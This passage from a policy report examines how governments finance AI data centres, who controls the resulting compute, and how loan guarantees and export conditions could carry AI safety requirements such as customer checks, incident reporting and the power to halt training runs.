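| EU gigafactories, seven sites at full size | About 650 MW | No winners chosen |
| Canada's pledge | 500 MW | Promised in the November budget |
| Humain's unfinished projects | Up to 384 MW | Partly under construction |
| Abu Dhabi's first phase and Ajman | 300 MW | Close to operation |
| Lanarkshire | Perhaps 25 MW | Under construction |
| **Public total** | **About 1,860 MW** | |
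| OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 1,900 MW | In use |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus, the part Nvidia guarantees | 4,250 MW | Planned |
| Fluidstack's sites for Anthropic | 1,430 MW | In development |
| Bell's data centre in Saskatchewan | 1,200 MW | Planned |

The public projects together would provide about as much compute as OpenAI alone was using a year ago. They also overlap with the private ones, since OpenAI is to be one of the operators in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf targets, 3 gigawatts for Humain and 5 for the Abu Dhabi campus, would raise the public total substantially if their owners met them. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, and the two targets together would be less than 8% of that.

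Private companies build quickly, which widens the gap. In June 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its gigafactories. By December 2025 Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, each more powerful than an H100. A year later the EU was still collecting bids. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. In late 2025, chip makers were shipping 600,000 H100-equivalents about every 12 days.

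For the host countries, though, the effect could be large. The EU had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If that share held for all the chips sold by then, the EU had under a million H100-equivalents, and the gigafactories could add more than 60%. Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centres, and its pledge alone could raise that to 800. Public money produces these gains only if the projects would not have gone ahead without it, which is doubtful for a site that a hyperscaler is ready to rent.

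Public finance can give a country useful domestic capacity without noticeably changing the world's distribution of compute. Reducing the US share would take far more money or a slump in American data center construction.

### Control at three levels

A more sceptical view is that public money changes where data centres are built, while the same American companies keep control and sell more. The table classifies the projects by territory, operator (whoever runs the computers and decides who can use them) and chip supplier.

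| Project | Territory | Operator | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanarkshire | UK | CoreWeave (US), in DataVita's buildings | Probably Nvidia (US) |
| EU gigafactories | EU | Not chosen; foreign cloud companies may rent capacity | Not fixed, but very probably American |
| Sites financed by India's NaBFID | India | Not published; hyperscalers are among those interested | Not published |
| IndiaAI's subsidised computing | India | Indian cloud companies such as Yotta | Nvidia (US) for the largest award |
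| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state company | AMD and Nvidia (US) |
| First phase in Abu Dhabi | UAE | OpenAI and Oracle (US), in G42's buildings | American |
| Rapidus | Japan | None, since it is a chip factory | Would make chips in Japan, mostly for foreign customers |

Every project is on the territory of the government that supports it, but only the Humain and Indian cloud projects clearly put a domestic firm in charge of the computers. None of the data centres is known to have a domestic chip supplier.

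The operator level is hard to judge. Hawkins and colleagues classify a data centre by the nationality of its owner, which would make the Lanarkshire buildings British, but CoreWeave has leased all the capacity and chooses the customers. The same problem arises in Abu Dhabi, where G42 builds and two American companies operate. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw a similar distinction between a company's home country and the place where it produces. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position linked to its companies and four on its territory. They conclude that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

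Rapidus is the only project that affects the supply of chips, and its effect depends on how one defines a supplier. Hawkins and colleagues use the nationality of the company that sells the chip. Chips made in Hokkaido for an American designer would therefore count as American, just as Nvidia's chips do when TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Japan could inspect the factory and would have a claim on its output in an emergency, but it wouldn't own the design.

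The sceptics are therefore mostly right about chips and partly right about operators. Stanford HAI found that the sovereignty products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI give buyers more domestic control but "often reconfigure" their dependence on foreign companies. Tech Policy Press calls this "sovereignty as a service" and quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying, "Every country needs sovereign AI."

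Nvidia has a commercial interest in national compute programmes. Four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Google and Amazon, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, also design their own. These programmes give Nvidia customers who are much less likely to become competitors.

But the claim that public finance adds to American sales is weaker. As long as Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, another customer would probably have bought any chip that goes to Scotland. Public money then changes where the chip goes, as supporters say, and Nvidia gains mainly if the extra demand raises prices. In a slump, governments would buy chips that nobody else wanted, and the subsidy to chip makers would be much larger.

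Most of the public support goes to newer cloud companies and state-owned ones. Of the five largest owners of compute, only Oracle is the named operator of any project in the table. The support may therefore slightly reduce the big five's share of ownership, although CoreWeave, one of the newer companies, is American like the big five.

Hosting compute still matters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can require foreign cloud companies to work with local partners and keep certain data in the country. They compare large hosts to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that a country with a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to switch it off.

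That threat would be expensive for a guarantor to carry out. If the British government closed the Lanarkshire sites, CoreWeave would presumably stop paying rent, DataVita would miss its loan payments, and the National Wealth Fund would have to pay the banks. The foreign company could also retaliate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a model running in a local data centre soon falls behind if its provider stops sending updates.

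### Who gets computing time

National control of a data centre doesn't ensure that local researchers or small companies can use it. Canada's pledge of 500 megawatts, which the government announced on 5 November 2026, is the clearest attempt to deal with this problem.

Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design Canada's earlier C$2 billion compute strategy, told BetaKit that small AI companies face a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Developers need large commitments before they can build, and a young company can't make one alone. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab, a Canadian start-up, says that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price".

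The government's planned backstop for groups of small companies seems designed to get round this. If 50 start-ups each committed to 10 megawatts, a lender would normally have to assess 50 weak borrowers. With the backstop, it could rely on the government to pay for any capacity the start-ups stopped using. The government has used similar tools for carbon-capture and mining projects.

The cost could be high. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre can earn nearly $200 million a month, so 500 megawatts would earn about $12 billion a year. If five of the 50 start-ups failed and nobody else wanted their share, the government would owe about $1.2 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole earlier strategy. This estimate uses short-term prices, and long contracts would cost less. The government could also resell most of the unused time while compute is scarce.

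Mullin thinks 500 megawatts would be a lot today but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Building it would cost about $22 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, so nearly all the money would have to come from private investors. They may accept the backstop and still prefer larger tenants, so the government would have to use the contract to reserve the capacity for small Canadian firms. It has not yet published any terms.

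The pledge mentions companies but not university researchers, who can't outbid companies for computing time. Reserving 1% of the 500 megawatts for them would provide about 4,600 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio, slightly more than India's largest award to a single start-up. At the same short-term prices, it would cost about $120 million a year.

Other programmes differ on who gets access. The EU plans to let public bodies and innovative small firms use its share of the gigafactories free of charge, and about a third of IndiaAI's registered users are researchers or academic institutions. The announcements about Lanarkshire do not mention reserving computing time for anyone. A government that buys computing time can decide who uses it, but one that guarantees a building loan gets that right only if it negotiates for it separately.

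### Building together or separately

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies coordinate their building of AI compute through a "compute coalition", a loose network of countries that would not need a formal organisation. Members would speed up approval of each other's investments, invest jointly in critical minerals, work together on AI safety research and agree common rules on transparency and incident reporting.

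Proponents of building AI compute in allied countries mainly argue that the United States can't build enough on its own. Its grid is short of capacity, local opposition to data centres is growing, and it produces less than half as much electricity as China. Among its allies, Canada could provide hydropower, northern Europe wind and a cool climate, and Australia solar power. Proponents also warn against relying too much on the Gulf, because of the risk of war and its governments' ties to China.

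The United States could also give members preferential access to advanced chips, as the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule did by sorting countries into tiers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would prefer to negotiate the tiers with allies and link access to shared standards, such as those for data-centre security.

The coalition would spread data centres to more countries but do little about the other two levels of control. One of its stated purposes is to "bind the free world into the U.S. technology ecosystem". A member would get chips more reliably, but only while the U.S. government considered it a good partner. That may be acceptable to a government that mainly fears Chinese dominance, but it is a poor bargain for one that wants protection from changes in American policy.

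Without coordination, many governments may bid for the same chips and push up prices. The public projects in the comparison table would need about $56 billion of hardware, or roughly $19 billion a year over three years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put world spending on data centres in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, of which perhaps $650 billion is for hardware. The public projects would account for about 3% of that hardware spending. If chip makers couldn't increase supply, and buyers cut their purchases by half a per cent for every 1% rise in price, prices would rise by about 6%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because chip makers are expanding production and private companies would have bought some of these chips anyway.

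Duplication is a more serious problem for training the most advanced models than for running existing ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that a 100-megawatt site is no longer large enough for frontier training. In its first stage, the EU is dividing 220,000 H100-equivalents among seven sites of 25,000 to 40,000 each, far less than Abilene had a year ago. Dividing compute does much less harm when running models, because separate sites can answer different users' requests. It also protects against a power cut or attack at any one site.

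The coalition proposal wouldn't necessarily prevent this duplication. Under the proposal, governments would remove obstacles to building and avoid subsidising data centres, but it includes no process for deciding which country should build the large sites. Each government would still want one on its own territory, because a domestic site is the form of control that public finance can most easily buy.

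## Public finance as a means of safety oversight

Once a government has helped to pay for a data centre on its own territory, it may also want some say over the AI that companies develop there. Banks already make borrowers insure their buildings and submit accounts. A state that takes most of the risk on a loan could add safety conditions to the same contracts:

- The operator checks and records who its customers are.
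- It reports any customer that uses enough computing to train a very large model.
- The site meets a fixed standard of physical and computer security.
- The operator and its customers report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model.
- Inspectors can visit the site and read its records.
- The state can order the operator to halt a training run.

### Why compute is a practical point of control

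Using public finance to oversee AI safety depends on computing power being a good place to apply rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case that it is. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but not chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Regulators can count chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and a few companies make nearly all of them. Governments could therefore use compute to see who is developing powerful AI, direct resources towards uses they favour, and enforce rules by cutting off anyone who breaks them.

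The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so reaching that threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours. At October's rent of $2.74 per chip-hour, that costs about $19 million. The smallest EU gigafactory, with 25,000 chips in its first stage, could finish such a run in 12 days, and the Lanarkshire sites could in about 13 if they reach 25 megawatts.

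An operator could easily see from its billing records that one customer had used 7 million chip-hours. It would be harder to tell whether the customer had trained a model or used an existing one to answer millions of questions, and a developer could split the work among several operators. Sastry and colleagues also warned that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold misses more of the risky models each year.

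Most of the rules governments have adopted since then apply to AI developers, regardless of who owns the computers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold. It must then test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the site that houses it against attack. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state.

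Rules for companies that rent out computing power have made less progress than rules for AI developers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train powerful models, but the rule doesn't appear to have taken effect. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule set security standards for large data centres abroad, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. A data-centre operator therefore usually has fewer safety duties than the developer that rents its chips. Conditions on public finance could fill some of that gap.

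### What current deals require

The EU's gigafactory call and the American rules on chip exports to the Gulf have the most detailed public terms. The American rules show what a government can ask for when a project can't go ahead without it, though they are not a form of finance.

| Condition | EU gigafactories | US chip exports to the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Operators screen users, and a public body approves sensitive foreign access | The Commerce Department approves the companies that receive chips |
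| Reports of large training runs | Only the developer's duties under the AI Act | Not published |
| Security standards | EU cybersecurity law | "Rigorous", but not published |
| Incident reports | Only the developer's duties under the AI Act | Not published |
| Inspection | Yearly audit of the EU's share of computing time | The Commerce Department monitors compliance |
| Right to halt | None in the Regulation | The Commerce Department can stop further chip sales |

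The Regulation the Council of the EU adopted in January requires each gigafactory's contract to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU. The stated purpose is to protect the EU's strategic interests, autonomy and security, which is narrower than the phrase suggests. The yearly audit covers only the computing time the EU has paid for, so it would not show what a foreign cloud company did with the rest of the site. The public governance body must approve any significant change in a site's strategic purpose, but the Regulation otherwise protects the consortium's "operational autonomy".

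Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission wants technology that meets EU standards on "data protection, safety, security, and ethics". Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* lists the AI Act among the laws that the sites must follow, but the Act would apply to the sites and their customers anyway.

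Under the Regulation, the EU may give free computing time to projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". It will choose the projects through a competition. Nobody can recall an open model once it has been released, so the EU could have used the competition to require safety tests before release, but the Regulation doesn't list any.

Less is public about the British, Indian and Japanese terms. The announcements about Lanarkshire mention no conditions on customers, training runs or incidents, though the private contracts may contain some. NaBFID has not published its loan terms. India's computing subsidies give the state a better view of users, because a committee reads each proposal before awarding computing time, but the published scoring criteria do not include the harm a model might do. Japan's veto over Rapidus protects economic security and has no stated link to how customers use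 the chips.

### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not detail these requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them, which would also tell other buyers what to expect. More is known about Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42, for which the Biden administration required G42 to cut ties with Chinese technology firms. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* describes the agency that enforces such terms as understaffed and underfunded.

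In July 2026 the United States removed the licence requirement for G42, its subsidiary Core42 and Emirati government agencies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the same status to eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, which are to operate the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that no other Middle Eastern state has this status, so Humain still needs licences. Purchases made without a licence carry no licence conditions, so the November requirements may no longer cover G42's new orders, unless the two governments have separately agreed to keep them. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

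The approvals for G42 and Core42 still carry one strong condition. They expire on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department extends them, and if the two companies have not become American by then, they will have to apply again. This probably helps explain why G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued in 2025 that the United States could make continued access to chips depend on commitments from Gulf governments. G42's talks suggest that this works, but the United States has used its influence to change who owns the company, when it could have asked for reports on training runs or independent tests of models. The published criteria for approving other companies are US national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of complying with export rules.

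An exporting country can keep applying this pressure, because a data centre needs new chips every few years to remain competitive. A guarantor has no similar hold over a borrower once the banks have paid out the loan.

### Security against theft and the safety of models

Almost all the published conditions concern security. They are meant to keep chips away from China, sensitive data under local jurisdiction and outsiders off the site. Meeting them does not ensure that a model is safe, because safety depends on how the developer trained it, whether it behaves as intended, and how easily a user could get it to help with, say, a cyberattack.

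Security contributes to safety in two ways. It can stop thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards, which no regulator could make them restore. Restricting a site's internet connections also makes it harder for a model to act outside the limits its developer has set. A data-centre operator can control both protection against theft and internet access, so requirements for them make sensible conditions for a building loan.

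An operator normally has no access to its customers' models, and their contracts usually forbid it to look, so testing a model's behaviour has to involve the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would require such testing, including by independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has already let such evaluators in voluntarily. A National Wealth Fund condition on DataVita could not secure such testing, because DataVita rents out buildings and has no models to evaluate.

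### Whom a guarantor can hold to its conditions

The fund has a contract with DataVita, which leases its buildings to CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI developers. For a condition on training runs to bind the developers, DataVita would have had to negotiate it into its 15-year lease with CoreWeave, a much larger company, and CoreWeave would have had to include it in its contracts with developers. If a developer broke the condition, the fund could act only against DataVita, which would probably not have known.

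The fund would also find its sanctions awkward to use. If it declared DataVita in breach and the lenders stopped the project, the fund would still have to pay the banks 80% of each missed instalment. It would therefore be better to put the right to halt a customer's work in the lease, or in a direct agreement between the state and the operator, so that the state could stop one customer without putting the loan into default.

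The state can demand the most from a borrower before it signs the guarantee, but no more than the guarantee is worth to that borrower. In the Lanarkshire example, the guarantee saved DataVita at most about £2.4 million a year. Ten compliance staff at £150,000 each would use up £1.5 million of that. A borrower with other offers would reject conditions that cost more than the saving. Rapidus has no alternative source of ¥2 trillion, so Japan could ask for much more.

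Governments may have more bargaining power over safety through permits and power connections than through credit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening three months late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $178 million over its life. They argue that a government that can shorten approvals has considerable freedom to set terms with developers. A builder that would save three months should be willing to accept customer checks, metering and inspection that cost tens of millions of dollars. As with a guarantee, this bargaining power lasts only until the state gives its approval, unless the approval depends on continued compliance.

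The contracts will also outlast today's ideas about safety. CoreWeave's lease runs until 2041, and nobody in August 2026 could have written a sensible list of safety conditions for that year. The parties could agree to follow a public body's security standard as it changes, but lenders dislike obligations whose cost they can't predict. One compromise would be to cap the yearly cost of any new requirement and have the state pay anything above the cap.

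### When a slowdown costs the state money

A government that finances compute may lose money if AI companies slow down. The proposals Amodei published in November 2026 are a useful test of how serious this conflict of interest is. They include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much stronger model to help build its successors. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

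Lenders usually want a project's income, after running costs, to exceed its debt payments by some margin. If a site's income is 1.3 times its payments, it can lose about 23% (0.3 ÷ 1.3) of a year's income, equivalent to 84 days without any, and still make its payments. The table shows the ratio of income to debt payments if some or all of the site stops earning during the waits.

| Total waiting time in a year | Whole site idle | Half the site idle |
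|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 60 days | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 90 days | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| 180 days (two 90-day waits) | 0.66 | 0.98 |

A single 90-day wait with the whole site idle would leave the owner about 2% short of its yearly payments. If DataVita repaid its £252.5 million in equal yearly amounts over 15 years at 7%, it would owe about £27.7 million a year and fall short by less than £0.6 million, of which the fund would cover about £0.45 million. Timing could be a bigger problem, because borrowers often pay every quarter and a site with no reserve would miss a payment after losing 21 days' income in one quarter. Infrastructure lenders therefore often require borrowers to keep several months of payments in a separate account.

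These figures greatly overstate the effect of Amodei's proposal, because the chips would keep working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes wording under which companies could not use the new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". They could still test it, and the wait would not in itself stop them from selling it or running older models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research would continue with the best model already in use. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than people. This continued use of chips and models makes the wait cheap for lenders, but it also limits how much the wait slows AI development.

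A fixed lease protects the lenders further, because the tenant owes rent whether or not it uses the building. In Lanarkshire, a pause would affect the banks only if CoreWeave failed. CoreWeave's customers mostly agree to pay for capacity even if they don't use it, so a 90-day wait would probably not reduce its income much. But CoreWeave has little room for a longer slowdown. In the third quarter of 2026 its operating income was about 6% of its revenue, so a revenue fall of about 6%, with no change in costs, would have eliminated that income.

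CoreWeave might also get into financial trouble before any customer stopped paying, because it will probably have to borrow again to repay the debt due in 2027. If a government announced a long pause, lenders might refuse to lend or charge far more, without waiting to see the effect on revenue.

A longer slowdown is a real possibility. Amodei opposes a pause, but wants the government to be able to block a model's training as well as its release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risks very small, and recommends pausing AI research and development while the United States negotiates with China. In a longer slowdown, the 84-day margin would be irrelevant, and lenders would depend on what else companies could do with the chips.

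A state's incentive to resist a slowdown in AI depends on the form of its support. A guarantor loses only if a borrower defaults and gains nothing extra if AI companies grow quickly, so a modest slowdown doesn't affect it. A shareholder loses from any fall in expected growth. Abu Dhabi, which owns part of G42 and, through MGX, some of OpenAI, therefore has a stronger financial reason to resist a slowdown than Britain. The EU's purchases of computing time are fixed, so a fall in demand would leave it overpaying but wouldn't increase its bill.

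The effect on a treasury also depends on the kind of slowdown. If governments stopped companies building new data centres, existing sites would become scarcer and probably more valuable, so a treasury with several guarantees might gain. If they limited how much companies could use their chips, those sites would lose value. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. The chips could then serve customers, but the extra supply would lower rents. A government with money at risk might therefore favour limits on construction over limits on use, whatever the effect on safety.

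Britain's fund has guaranteed only £202 million, so a government that resisted a slowdown would more likely be thinking of jobs, tax revenue and its reputation with investors than of losses on the guarantees. In Japan, a default on the planned loans to Rapidus could cost up to ¥1.6 trillion, and the ministry responsible for the factory also has a large say in the country's AI policy.

A government could reduce the conflict when it signs the guarantee. The fund and the banks could agree that an official halt postpones DataVita's payments instead of causing a default. Postponing 90 days of payments, about £6.8 million, would cost about £0.5 million for each year of delay at 7% interest, which the government could pay. It could also give the decision to halt a model to a regulator that has no role in the financing and doesn't answer to the ministry that arranged it.

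### Whether more sites make rules harder to enforce

The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, and five American companies own most of it. One government can therefore regulate most of the places where developers train the largest models. Each new national site gives another government some control over training, and some governments will compete for customers by applying less scrutiny. A developer that faced a training limit in one country could rent chips in another. An agreement to pause would also need more governments to sign, and each might have loans or shares to protect.

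So far this effect is small, because the public projects add up to only about as much computing as OpenAI used in late 2025. If the host countries adopted the common reporting standards that Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend for democracies, each additional country would be another enforcer. But they would have to agree before building, because strict rules would be more expensive for a country that already has guaranteed loans to protect.

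A publicly financed site should be easier to supervise than a private one in the same country. The state knows who owns it, receives its accounts, and can require meters and customer records in the original design, which costs less than adding them later. The EU's public governance bodies will have some of this information from the start. A government without a financing contract has to rely on legislation, and until it passes a law it may not know which companies rent chips on its territory.

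Supervising these sites would mostly reveal medium-sized training runs and the everyday use of models, since developers do their largest runs at private American sites built without guarantees. The medium-sized runs still deserve attention because even the smallest gigafactory could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 12 days, or about 30 times a year. Its operator would be well placed to tell the Commission if a developer had failed to report such a run.
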